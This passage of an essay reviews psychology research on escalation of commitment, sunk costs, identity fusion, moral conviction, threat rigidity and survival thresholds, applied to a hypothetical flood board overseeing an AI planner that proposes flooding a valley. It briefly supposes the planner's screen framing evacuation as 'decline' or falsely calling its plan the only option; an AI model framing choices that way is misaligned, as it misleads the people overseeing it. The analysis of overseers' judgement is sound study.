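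The replication had a sample 50% larger than Staw's and an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two groups, though a joint effect of responsibility and failure is harder to detect. Only 11% of the participants split the money evenly, so most of them apparently didn't just pick the easy answer. But Białek and colleagues left out Staw's written justification step because they thought it might affect the results by improving people's memory of the case. If escalation comes from self-justification, that step could help produce it. Members of a real board have usually defended their decisions in public, so Staw's version is closer to their situation.

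Other attempts have also given mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the part of Staw's design in which people had chosen a failing division, and saw no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funding, and others gave the two divisions similar amounts. Białek and colleagues cite one study that found escalation in simulated management decisions, another that did not find it in marketing, and a third that found it among German but not Chinese participants. The open-science group FORRT's replication record lists one failed attempt and one with a mixed outcome for Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

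*Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) may help explain the inconsistency. Martens and Orzen rebuilt the experiment with the standard methods of experimental economics and varied whether the bad news came with a financial loss. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a loss and they had made the investment themselves. Responsibility might therefore matter mainly to people who have actually lost something, unlike students reading about an imaginary company.

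The evidence for the sunk-cost effect is firmer. Across 98 effect sizes from studies published between 1976 and 2013, the average was about half a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen person with a sunk cost would lean further towards the costlier option than a randomly chosen person without one about 64% of the time. The average was 0.43 standard deviations for decisions to put more into a project and 0.57 for decisions to use something already bought, but this difference could be due to chance. Familiarity with economics did not reliably protect people from the effect. In continuing projects, the effect was larger when more time had passed since the first investment, though longer projects may also have taken more effort.

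Results vary widely around these averages, and most of the experiments used hypothetical choices. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse effect when they made real choices. However, in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a plainly better one, yet 23% kept the worse ticket. The ordinary tendency to overvalue what one owns explained only about a third of this.

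Past investment probably sways people by a moderate amount on average. Having made the original decision themselves may sway them further, though this is less certain and more believable when a failure has hurt them. Both conditions apply to the flood board, which ordered the postponement and now faces its consequences. But none of these experiments put lives at risk, so they give the board a reason to check for escalation but don't show how large it will be.

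### The pull towards doing something

Bad news also makes people want to act. When a football team has just lost, most people expect a coach who keeps the same players and loses again to feel more regret than one who tries new players and also loses. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, suggest that this preference for action contributed to Staw's result. The students in his study had to allocate money, so putting more into the failing division may have felt like doing something about it.

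Feldman and Wong tested the idea with a scenario in which a company had spent half of a $10 million budget on a device to hide aircraft from radar, then learned that a competitor had brought out a better one. In one version, the project would close unless the participant acted to fund it. In the other, it would continue unless the participant acted to stop it. Participants rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

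In the first experiment, with 82 students in Hong Kong, average willingness to continue was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping did. The difference was smaller in the later experiments, and in the second it was not statistically significant. Across all four experiments, describing continuing as the action raised willingness to continue by 0.37 standard deviations (95% CI 0.21 to 0.53). About 60% of the time, a randomly chosen person who read that continuing required action would be more willing to continue than one who read that stopping did.

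Flooding the valley and evacuating the town are both actions, so an urge to act doesn't favour either plan. It mostly discourages the flood board from waiting for an inspection. But if the planner's screen shows a choice between "act" and "decline", with the evacuation hidden under "decline", the urge favours flooding the valley. The board could remove that advantage by describing both plans as orders it might give.

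The kind of mistake that people last made may matter as well. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, distinguish errors of commission, such as continuing with a project that fails, from errors of omission, such as dropping one that would have succeeded. (These terms have a different meaning in research on automation bias.)

In the first study, 126 managers imagined running innovation at a company that makes car sensors. The company had spent €15.68 million on a new airbag sensor and needed €3 million more to launch it, but the forecasts for profit, sales and market share were all below target. Before deciding, the managers read about their last project, a brake sensor. Some read that they had backed its launch and it had failed. The others read that they had advised against launching it and a competitor had then succeeded with a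 similar product. Managers in the second group were more willing to fund the failing airbag sensor, by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale.

The effect was in the same direction in a second study, in which 176 managers made the earlier mistake themselves, and it was modest in both studies. Neither study included managers with no earlier mistake, so the result could mean that a missed opportunity makes people escalate, that a failed launch makes them cautious, or both. Nickel and colleagues predicted that anticipated regret would explain the difference, but it did so only for some managers, depending on how strongly they were motivated by gains or by avoiding losses.

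Flood board members who remember last week's postponement as a failure to act may be readier to support the next bold plan, while those who remember it as relying too long on the levee may be readier to give up on the levee and evacuate. How members describe that meeting could help an investigator tell which view they hold.

### When escalation favours a drastic action

Participants in these experiments decided whether to put more into the same division or project, not whether to approve a drastic new action. Escalation research therefore predicts that people will persist in a failing course, and that they will approve a drastic new action only if it would rescue that course or spare them from admitting that it had failed.

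The flood board has kept people in their homes and relied on the levee. If flooding the valley keeps the levee from failing, nobody in the town has to leave, and last week's decision not to evacuate looks sound. Ordering an evacuation now would concede that the town should have left last week, when there was more time. Board members who want to avoid that concession may favor flooding the valley more strongly than the evidence warrants.

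Flooding somebody else's valley would also embarrass the board, because it would show that the levee was too low. But the board could blame that on an exceptionally high river, while it could blame the postponement only on itself and the planner.

If the board had a different history, escalation would push it in another direction:

| What the board did earlier | The choice that protects the earlier decision | The mistake to watch for |
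|---|---|---|
| Postponed an evacuation | Flood the valley | Wrongful approval |
| Began an evacuation that is now stalling | Send more buses | Wrongful refusal |
| Spent years arguing that the valley need never flood | Leave the valley alone | Wrongful refusal |
| Took office this morning | Neither | None from escalation |

The second row is easy to overlook. A board that has staked its reputation on an evacuation may keep sending buses into blocked roads after flooding has become the better choice, and outsiders might see this as admirable restraint.

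When two options are close, a small distortion can change the decision. With the doubtful forecast and the good evacuation plan, for example, the board should refuse, because flooding would save 50 lives in the town and kill 60 people in the valley. If reluctance to admit a mistake leads the members to put the evacuation's chance of working at 73% instead of 75%, flooding seems to save 70 lives and they approve it. They can make this error without lying to one another or ignoring any evidence.

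When one option is much better, past commitment must distort a board's judgment more to change its decision. If the threat has a 90% chance of being real and the evacuation only a 50% chance of working, a board committed to its evacuation would have to overestimate the evacuation's chance of success by about 27 percentage points before it wrongly refused to flood. Escalation is therefore most dangerous in close decisions, where members can also most easily persuade themselves that they are following the numbers.

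Even a wrongful approval that protects an earlier decision may have a cause other than escalation. The board members might have approved out of fear, or because the planner had usually been right. To attribute the approval to escalation, an investigator would have to show that a board without this history would probably have decided differently.

### The newcomer test

Before deciding, the board can check its reasoning by asking whether someone with the same facts but no part in the earlier decisions would approve. This newcomer test uses the same comparison as Staw's experiment, in which half of the students were newcomers who had inherited another executive's choice.

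For example, Białek and colleagues cite research on doctors who continue an unsuccessful treatment that they would not start for another patient with identical symptoms. If the second patient should not receive the treatment, the doctor needs a medical reason to keep giving it to the first, such as the danger of stopping suddenly, and the weeks already spent on it do not count as one.

The newcomer needs to know everything learned so far that bears on the present situation. If the planner's forecast was wrong last week, that is evidence about its new forecast. If the postponement means the buses are still in their depot, the evacuation will take longer. But the newcomer would not have to answer for the decision to postpone.

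The test also applies to refusals. The board is angry at the planner over last week's advice, but a newcomer would not be and might still approve the flood.

A decision can pass the test and still be wrong, because a newcomer who read the same screen and believed the same false claim that the proposal was the only option would approve it as readily as the board. The test can reveal that the board's history is affecting its judgement, but the board still has to check the forecast and look for alternatives.

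A predecessor's investment may also influence newcomers. Białek and colleagues describe research in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had spent time and money on it. They considered whether their own participants had similarly taken on a predecessor's commitment, but rejected the idea because those participants favoured the successful division. In one study that Nickel and colleagues review, people escalated most for goals they had set themselves, less for assigned goals and least for inherited ones. This supports the test, but differences in responsibility did not explain the result, so it is unclear exactly why newcomers have an advantage.

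The experiments compare people who made an earlier choice with people who did not. They don't show that people who made the choice can escape its influence by asking what a newcomer would do. A member who badly wants to flood the valley may imagine a newcomer who agrees.

The board can make this harder by requiring a reason for any difference. If members think a newcomer would refuse but still want to approve, they should be able to name something they know that would change the newcomer's mind. For example, they might know that the farm track turns to mud after two days of rain. Having told the whole town last week that it was safe to stay would not be a good reason, because it wouldn't change the newcomer's mind.

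## Commitment to the mission and to the people it protects

A newcomer to the flood board has no past decision to defend, but may have joined out of love for the town, so the newcomer test can't detect errors that come from dedication. If every member would do almost anything to keep the town safe, they might all approve the flooding on weak evidence, and the newcomer they imagine might too.

A member may be committed to a goal, such as keeping the levee standing, feel bound to the people of the town, or hold a moral conviction that the town must be saved. These attachments often occur together. In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) measured moral conviction and a feeling of oneness with a cause in six studies on gun rights and abortion. The two correlated at 0.28 to 0.62, so someone can have one without much of the other.

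### A goal that outlasts its purpose

*Book Review* (2009) recounts how eight people from three expeditions died on Mount Everest in May 1996 after bad weather and a series of poor decisions. In the book under review, the management scholar D. Christopher Kayes examines why the climbers did not turn around. In his account, they identified so closely with reaching the summit that they kept pursuing it despite evidence that they should stop. Kayes calls this problem "goalodicy" in *Destructive goal pursuit*.

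Climbers on Everest plan a turnaround time, when they will start down whether or not they have reached the top. *Teamwork* (Kayes, 2006), a chapter of the book, describes how easy this time becomes to ignore when the sun is out, bottled oxygen brings on euphoria, and a storm is hard to imagine. But the climbers had also put a great deal of time and effort into getting there, so escalation of commitment would predict the same behaviour, and we can't separate the two explanations using Everest alone.

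Pilots can make a similar mistake with much less invested. In what aviation researchers call plan continuation, a crew keeps to its original plan, such as landing at the scheduled airport, after conditions have changed enough to call for a different one. The weather may worsen so gradually that no single report seems bad enough to justify diverting. Accident records give a one-sided picture of how often continuing is a mistake, though, because investigators seldom look at crews who continue and land safely.

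The flood board's purpose is to keep people alive, and holding the levee is one way of doing that. A member who has come to treat the levee as the goal will like the planner's proposal, because lowering the river would save the levee. An evacuation might save the same people, but losing the levee would still feel like defeat to that member. A newcomer set on a complete evacuation could make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to holding the levee.

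### Feeling at one with the town

Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a threat to the group feels like a threat to oneself. *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Swann, Gómez and colleagues, 2014) tested how fusion affects life-and-death choices. In one experiment, 607 students at a Spanish university imagined being trapped on a railway track in front of a train. They could call over five fellow citizens, who would die in their place, or do nothing and die themselves.

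Some students had 10 seconds to answer, and the others had no time limit. Among those strongly fused with Spain, the reported share who chose to die was 68% without the limit and 100% with it. Among weakly fused students, the share was 49% without the limit and 7% with it. The researchers dropped 152 students for answering too slowly under the limit or too quickly without it, which makes the comparison less trustworthy. With those students included, the effects were slightly weaker but still statistically significant.

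In another experiment, 1,368 students chose between their own life and the lives of one or five fellow Spaniards. Weakly fused students were more willing to die for five people (57%) than for one (32%). Strongly fused students were about equally willing in both cases (76% for five and 80% for one).

An overseer who reacted like the strongly fused students would pay too little attention to how many people were in danger. With a strong forecast and no alternative, the board should flood the valley if 2,000 people in the town would otherwise die. It should refuse if only 80 would die, because flooding would save an expected 58 lives but kill 60 people. A member who would do anything for a single neighbour may treat the two cases alike.

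The basic finding has held up outside Spain. *What Makes a Group Worth Dying for*, a large multinational study by Swann, Buhrmester and colleagues, found a widespread tendency for fused people to endorse extreme sacrifices. *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants and found an average correlation of 0.50 between fusion and extreme support for the group, such as willingness to fight or die for it. The correlation varied widely between studies and was weaker in older samples, which matters because board members are probably older than most students. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the theory.

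Psychologists still disagree about whether fusion is more than a strong form of ordinary group identification. Identification had a lower average correlation with extreme support for the group (0.37) than fusion did, but fusion's correlation was no higher in the unpublished studies. The flood board has reason to worry either way, because both kinds of attachment go with more extreme support.

A bigger difficulty in applying this research is that participants in the railway dilemmas offered their own lives, whereas the flood board would be giving up other people's. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* is a little closer to the board's situation. Fused activists were more willing than others to die for one fellow activist, even when they could have saved five opponents instead. Varmann and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.43 between fusion and hostility to outsiders, but from only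 four studies. It is reasonable to suspect that a strongly fused member would undervalue lives in the valley, though these results don't establish it.

An emergency could strengthen the attachment. According to *Identity Fusion*, a research overview, people strongly fused with their group are especially inclined to endorse action on its behalf when physiologically aroused, as frightened people usually are.

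### When saving the town is a moral must

A moral conviction is an attitude that a person sees as resting on a basic distinction between right and wrong. Someone who holds one about an outcome may care less about how an authority reaches it. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, tested this by giving 123 students a newspaper account of a murder case. Depending on the version, the suspect was clearly guilty, clearly innocent, or of uncertain guilt. In half the versions, he was tried fairly, sentenced to death and executed. In the others, he was on his way into court when a victim's father shot him dead.

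Students rated the fairness of the outcome from −4 to 4. When the suspect's guilt was unclear, they gave the execution an average of 0.35 and the shooting −1.29. When they knew he was guilty or knew he was innocent, having a trial made no statistically significant difference to their ratings.

In an earlier experiment with 136 students, the procedural fault was that a detective lied to get a search warrant. Whether the verdict matched the suspect's guilt explained 41% of the variation in how fair students found the outcome, while the procedure explained 3%. Students also rated the legal process as less fair when it acquitted a guilty man. Townspeople who are sure the valley must flood may similarly decide that any review ending in refusal was a bad one.

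Each version of the vigilante story had only about 20 readers, so Skitka and Houston could have missed a modest effect of procedure. The students also knew the truth about the suspect, so they had less to learn from a trial. The flood board does not know whether another option exists, but a member who believes the claim that there is none may feel as certain as those students did, and so see checking that claim as a formality that puts the town at risk.

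Later work supports a weaker version of the finding. *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns* (Skitka and Mullen, 2008) defends the finding against a challenge from the psychologists Napier and Tyler, but accepts that people's earlier opinion of a procedure sometimes predicts their later one. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which people tolerated lying and even violence when it achieved an end they morally preferred. People with stronger convictions about an issue also felt they had less choice when making decisions about it.

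The evidence is mixed on whether a member who feels at one with the town is even more likely to approve whatever is proposed if they also see its survival as a moral duty. The 2025 review *What Sustains Wars* argues that fighters are especially prone to costly sacrifices when they are fused with a group and share values that they treat as sacred. But Martel and colleagues found no sign that fusion, moral conviction and sacred values strengthened one another's effects. When they considered all three together, fusion was the strongest predictor of willingness to fight and die for a cause.

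### The social price of changing course

Overseers also have to consider what other people will think of them. The experiments by Dorison and colleagues that linked persistence with trust suggest what a member could lose by changing course. In the first, 429 people read about a chief executive whose company had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Readers rated the executive about 0.4 standard deviations higher on integrity and on benevolence for finishing the product than for abandoning it. The difference for ability was smaller and could have been due to chance.

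In the second experiment, each of 602 participants could send some of a small bonus to a person who had supposedly made the same choice as the executive. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the recipient could return part of it. Participants sent 60% of their bonus to people who had persisted and 47% to people who had stopped.

In the third experiment, 1,589 participants made the business decision themselves. Those who persisted chose to return 35% of the money they received, and those who stopped chose to return 31%, so the extra trust had some basis. The main analyses left out about a third of the people recruited for the three experiments because they had failed comprehension checks.

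An overseer who reverses a decision may therefore lose trust even when the reversal is right. The flood board would risk this by ordering an evacuation a week after telling everyone to stay, as would a member who approved the planner's proposal after promising that the valley would never flood. But there was no neutral executive for comparison, so the results could reflect a reward for persisting as much as a penalty for stopping. Participants were also no more likely to persist when they knew that others would see their choice, so it is uncertain how much fear of losing trust sways overseers, at least when only small sums are at stake.

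### The case for dedicated overseers

Dedicated people are often the best qualified to challenge the planner. A member who has worried about the river for twenty years may know which gauge sticks and which road floods first. That member also has a strong reason to check the forecast, because if the board floods the valley and the levee fails anyway, people will die in both places.

Detachment also has dangers. In the railway experiment, nearly all the weakly fused students under time pressure chose to save themselves and let five others die. An overseer who cares little about the town may likewise protect themselves, perhaps by refusing because inaction draws less blame, or by signing whatever the planner recommends so they can blame the planner.

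Moral conviction can also help an overseer to refuse. Skitka and colleagues describe a study of reactions to a US Supreme Court ruling on physician-assisted suicide, in which the strength of people's convictions on the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier views of the court's legitimacy. Martel and colleagues cite research in which Americans with a moral conviction against torture held out against a majority that supported torturing suspected terrorists. A board member who joined to protect people from the river may see that deliberately flooding people's homes betrays that purpose, and may say so even if the chair and the planner want to go ahead.

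Strong attachment may even prompt a search for alternatives. Swann and colleagues asked some participants to think aloud about a railway dilemma. Strongly fused people who declined to sacrifice themselves tended to insist that there must be a way to save everyone. This was wishful thinking, because the dilemma allowed no such way. In a real flood, though, the same refusal to accept the choice could lead someone to remember the farm track. This is more likely if the member cares about the valley too, because someone attached only to the town has less reason to look for an alternative to flooding its neighbours.

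Dedication should therefore help most when board members care about everyone the decision affects, and care more about keeping people alive than about the levee or any other means of doing so. It should also help when they are still unsure of the facts, since Skitka and Houston's students cared about procedure when they did not know whether the suspect was guilty. The risk of wrongful approval is greatest when members feel sure that nothing else will work and the people who would suffer are strangers. Time pressure strengthened the Spanish students' existing leanings, so it would probably push a board that cares mainly about the town further in the town's favour.

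Wrongful refusal is most likely when the conviction concerns the action itself. A member who is certain that flooding a valley is always wrong will resist good arguments as firmly as bad ones, and may refuse even when flooding it is the only way to save 2,000 people. All of this is inference from studies of students and survey participants, who never had to make such a decision.

### Saving the town and restraining the planner

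The flood board has a duty to save the town and a duty to stop the planner from doing harm that the facts do not justify. These duties are compatible in principle, because the board can fulfill both by approving the flooding of the valley if the facts justify it. But the board has to decide before it can be sure of the facts, and while it is unsure, refusing seems to restrain the planner but fail the town.

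Members are also unlikely to give the duties equal weight if they know the people in the town better than the people in the valley, whom restraint would protect.

The duties require different decisions in the case with the doubtful forecast and the good evacuation plan. The board should refuse to flood the valley, but a board that thought only of saving the town would approve the flooding.

Even after a sound refusal, there is a one-in-eight chance in this case that the levee and the evacuation both fail, killing 2,000 people in the town. The members would then have to tell the families that they had turned down a plan with a better chance of saving them. Giving the two duties to separate bodies might ease this conflict, but a board that holds both will feel that it is failing the town even when it is right to refuse.

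## Whether a threat to survival makes people bolder or more rigid

Researchers have predicted that a threat to survival will make people bolder, and also that it will make them more rigid. A flood board that fears it is failing the town may seize on the planner's proposal, or it may go on piling sandbags because that is what it knows how to do. Work on animals, poverty and war explains why those who expect to fall short of what they need take bigger risks. Work on organisations describes threat rigidity, in which threatened people use less information, leave decisions to fewer people and fall back on familiar responses. Boldness would make the board more willing to approve a drastic action it has never tried, while rigidity would seem to make it more likely to refuse.

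### When a gamble improves the odds

A survival threshold is the level of some resource or result below which a group does not survive. Suppose that a plan's possible results follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the results spread around the mean. If the group needs a result of at least T, its chance of survival is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

The fraction is the distance from the mean up to the threshold, measured in standard deviations, and Φ converts it into the chance of falling short. When the mean is below T, the fraction is positive, and a larger σ shrinks it, which lowers that chance. When the mean is above T, the fraction is negative, and a larger σ brings it closer to zero, which raises the chance. If two plans have the same mean, the group should choose the more variable one when it expects to fall short and the steadier one when it expects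 to have enough.

Suppose a party stranded in the mountains needs 100 units of supplies to last until rescue. The safe plan, foraging near the camp, yields 90 units on average with a standard deviation of 5. The drastic plan, abandoning the camp to look for a depot, yields 70 on average with a standard deviation of 30.

| Units the party needs | Safe plan succeeds | Drastic plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
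| 100 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 94 | 21% | 21% |
| 80 | 97.7% | 37% |

If the party needs 100 units, the drastic plan of leaving the camp makes survival about seven times as likely, although it yields 20 fewer units on average. If the party needs only 80, leaving is much the worse choice. Whoever estimates the need therefore largely decides which plan the party chooses.

The drastic plan has a lower average outcome, so it isn't always the better choice even when the safe plan is expected to fall short. If 92 units are needed, the safe plan falls short on average but still succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 23% for the drastic plan.

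Leaving the camp by mistake is also worse than staying by mistake. Leaving when the party needs only 80 units lowers its chance of survival by 61 percentage points, while staying when it needs 100 lowers it by 14. A party that thinks it needs either 80 or 100 units should therefore leave only if it is more than 82% sure that it needs 100.

In the flood case, the planner estimates how much water the levee can withstand. Even if the river forecast is right, an estimate that is too low could make a drastic plan look necessary, and one that is too high could make it look needless. The formula also counts only the group's survival, so it leaves out the deaths in the valley.

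### Evidence from animals and from people short of money

The formula comes from research on small birds in winter, which must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015) set out the derivation in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*. Biologists call the result the energy budget rule: a bird should choose the feeding place with steady returns if it expects to store enough energy, and the one with variable returns if it doesn't.

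Animals often fail to follow the rule. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. They also warn that low reserves don't always make risk worthwhile. An animal that has to survive many nights gains less from barely getting through tonight, because it would start the next day with almost no reserves. A town may likewise face another flood next week, when a valley that is already full can't hold more water.

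For people, the threshold is usually an amount of money. *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) describes a version called the desperation threshold model, which assumes that some basic needs can't be partly met. A tenant who pays 90% of the rent can still lose the home, so the last 10% is worth far more than the first. The model predicts that people just above the threshold will be especially careful, while people below it will take risks they would otherwise avoid.

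Laboratory results fit this model well. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) describes an experiment in which 115 Canadian students picked apples in a computer game and earned $2 if they gathered enough to "survive the week". Some trees gave steady yields, and others had the same average yield but varied more. The more likely a steady tree was to leave the students short, the more often they chose a variable one. But the experimenters told the students exactly how many apples they needed, and nobody can give a board considering a levee such an exact threshold.

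Evidence from real hardship is more mixed. de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, surveyed 472 adults in France and the UK monthly for a year. Participants chose between a 50% chance of €800 and a series of sure amounts from €100 to €700. In Du Buisson de Courson's breakdown of the answers, 6% of the whole sample showed extreme risk-taking, which meant preferring the gamble even to amounts such as a sure €500, and 17% always turned the gamble down. Among the 5% of answers from people who felt most at risk of destitution or of losing their home or job, both figures were higher, at 12% and 24%.

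Desperate people gambled more, but extreme caution was still twice as common. When the researchers fitted two connected straight lines to the data, risk-taking fell as people felt poorer, then rose again at the very bottom. They did not find the same clear pattern when they looked at income and bills instead, and a smooth curve fitted the data no better than a single straight line. The gambles were also hypothetical.

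For *Living on the Edge*, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people in France with very low incomes. Most of those close to the threshold but still above it put safety first. Risky or antisocial acts such as stealing appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside help. A board that can call on a neighbouring town's buses may also be less inclined to gamble than one that believes it has no outside help.

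Disasters have had mixed effects on risk-taking. In one study in Du Buisson de Courson's review, Australian homeowners who had lost property in an unexpected flood took more risk in a gambling task than neighbours whose houses stood just above the waterline. Other studies found that people exposed to disasters or conflict became more cautious. The model allows for both results, since a loss can push someone below the threshold or leave them just above it. But this makes the model hard to refute unless researchers know where the threshold was.

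### Gambling for resurrection

Leaders may have their own survival threshold, the result they need to stay in office. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse a head of state who knows more about a war than the public does. The public can't tell whether going to war was wise given the facts at the time, so it has to judge the leader by the result. The prospect of removal deters reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, a leader who would lose office by stopping has a reason to fight on ("gambling for resurrection"), even when a well-informed public would want to stop.

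A similar rule could distort the flood board's choice. Suppose an evacuation would certainly save 1,800 of the 2,000 people in danger, while flooding the valley has a 40% chance of saving all 2,000 and a 60% chance of saving only 1,000. The evacuation saves 400 more people on average and spares the valley. But if voters will remove the board after any deaths in the town, the members are certain to lose their seats if they evacuate and have a 40% chance of staying in office if they flood the valley.

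Even members who don't care about their seats could make the same mistake if they define saving the town as saving everyone in it, because the evacuation would then count as a certain failure. A levee has something like a threshold, because it either holds or breaks. But an evacuation can partly succeed, and the 1,800 people who get out survive whatever happens to the rest.

Being blamed for starting the trouble may increase the temptation. In a doctoral thesis, Prorok argues that leaders held responsible for a war are more likely to be punished if it goes badly, and so have more reason to prolong it in the hope of a turnaround. The flood board is similarly responsible for postponing the evacuation. This motive differs from escalation caused by sunk costs, because the members could accept that last week's decision is past and still fear what voters will do next month. The newcomer test can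 expose this motive too.

Voters could reduce the pressure by judging the board on what it knew when it decided. This may be difficult, on Downs and Rocke's argument, because outsiders seldom have that information. Voters who judge by results may also remove a leader who made the best possible decision in a hard case. The threat of removal is meant to stop leaders from taking reckless risks or doing too little, so dropping it altogether would bring those problems back.

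### Losses and shortfalls

Gambling to reach a threshold can be rational, but people also gamble when no threshold is at stake. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger average loss, 3,200 pounds, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to explain such choices. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, and tend to take risks to avoid a likely loss.

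This pattern has held up much better than Staw's escalation result. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the original questions with 4,098 participants in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker than in 1979.

The two theories make different predictions about the stranded party. Suppose it needs 100 units, had 130 yesterday and has 110 today. The threshold model predicts that it will protect what it has, because it still has enough. Prospect theory predicts that it may gamble to recover the 20 it lost. Houston and Rosenström reject the idea that the energy budget rule justifies prospect theory in evolutionary terms, because the rule describes rational choices and prospect theory describes departures from them.

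Both tendencies can operate at once. Du Buisson de Courson reports experiments in which Mishra and colleagues separately varied whether students could meet a need and whether the wording described gains or losses. Students took more risks when they were going to fall short and when they read about losses, but the prospect of falling short had a considerably larger effect.

A flood board can check which influence is affecting its members' votes by rewording the options. "Two hundred people will die" and "1,800 of the 2,000 will live" describe the same evacuation. If rewording the option changes a member's vote, the member was responding to the wording, since the flood danger is the same in both versions.

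### The case for rigidity

Staw, who ran the investment experiment with business students, published the threat-rigidity thesis in 1981 with Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton. Amabile and Conti (1999) summarise the theory's definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. Staw and his colleagues based the thesis on a review of earlier studies and applied it at three levels.

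- An individual pays attention to fewer things and relies on well-learned responses. A board member might watch the one gauge they know and ignore the others.
- A group closes ranks behind its leader and pushes members to agree. The board might stop listening to the member who keeps mentioning the farm track.
- An organisation moves decisions up to fewer people and uses fewer channels of information. The town's emergency service might send every question to its director and stop taking reports from junior crews.

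At each level, people handle less information and control tightens. Both changes push the person or group towards the dominant response, which is the one they have learned best.

According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, people often forget the prediction's conditions. Staw and colleagues predicted that a threatened group would unite if it blamed the threat on something outside itself and believed it could win. If it blamed its own failings or expected to lose, they predicted weaker cohesion, less stable leadership and more dissent.

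They also did not treat rigidity as always harmful. If this flood resembles the last ten, the response that worked in those floods will probably work again, and the board would waste time devising a new one. Rigidity does the most harm when conditions have changed so much that old lessons no longer apply.

### Testing the rigidity thesis

Gladstein and Reilly (1985) tested the thesis with 24 groups playing a management game called Tycoon. Groups under threat used less information, as the thesis predicts, but they did not centralise control.

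Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, looked more closely at control. They paired each of 78 men at a US Navy technical school with a partner on a video screen, either a lieutenant who outranked him or a seaman he outranked. Each man judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's answer and then made a final choice. The patterns gave no real basis for an answer, and the experimenters had the partner disagree most of the time.

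Some of the men expected a small release of tear gas during the task, though none came, and believed that only their own final score would count for the team. Both the lower-ranking and the higher-ranking men in this group deferred more to their partner. If stress centralises authority, the lower-ranking men should have deferred more, as they did, but the higher-ranking men should have deferred less.

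| The participant's rank | Kept own answer without stress | Kept own answer under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the partner's | 57% | 41% |
| Higher than the partner's | 73% | 60% |

Driskell and Salas considered it good that higher-ranking people became more receptive. In a real team it often would be, because a subordinate may know something the leader doesn't. But the partner's answers in this task contained no useful information, so the men gained nothing by giving up their own judgement. Under stress, a flood board might become more open to bad forecasts as well as good objections.

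The results for lower-ranking men fit what happens on flight decks. Driskell and Salas cite a study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing. A quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer did not take control.

Driskell and Salas suggest, but did not test, that size explains why small groups don't centralise. The head of a large agency can rely on a few trusted advisers, but in a small team, the other members may be the leader's only sources of information. If they are right, a five-member flood board might share information quite well even while its agency sends every decision to the top.

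Even individuals don't always become rigid under threat. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Laycock found that threatened people made worse decisions but were less likely to stick with one option and responded more to short-term rewards. A board that behaved this way would change plans too readily, perhaps abandoning a workable evacuation after one bad report.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of work on the thesis. They concluded that researchers had often departed from its assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop it. They called for clearer evidence on which threats make people rigid and under what conditions, and for better ways to track the effects over time. There is some support for the claim that people under threat use information more narrowly, but it isn't safe to assume that a frightened board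 will hand control to its chair or refuse anything new.

### Reconciling the two

A threat to survival might make people bolder under some conditions and more rigid under others. Researchers could test whether the response depends on the type of threat, how close the group is to its threshold, or which response is already familiar. These explanations lead to different predictions about how overseers would react to a drastic AI proposal that is new to them.

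| What makes the difference | The board leans towards approval if | The board leans towards refusal if |
|---|---|---|
| Type of threat | It expects its usual defences to fail | It expects the levee and its leaders to prevail |
| Closeness to the threshold | The evacuation looks barely inadequate | The evacuation looks barely adequate |
| Familiarity | It is used to following the planner | It is used to relying on the levee |

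In theory, both accounts could hold if a group's response depends on the type of threat. Staw and colleagues expected groups to become more united when they thought they could win, and under the threshold model a gamble makes sense when the usual methods will probably fail. A board that trusts its levee would then resist the planner's proposal, while one that no longer trusts the levee, or its own judgment after last week's postponement, would be more open to it. But Staw and colleagues' 1981 prediction for groups that expect to lose concerns dissent and leadership, and a divided board may be unable to agree on anything drastic. The explanation is plausible but poorly tested, since DeBode and colleagues still list the nature of the threat as an open question.

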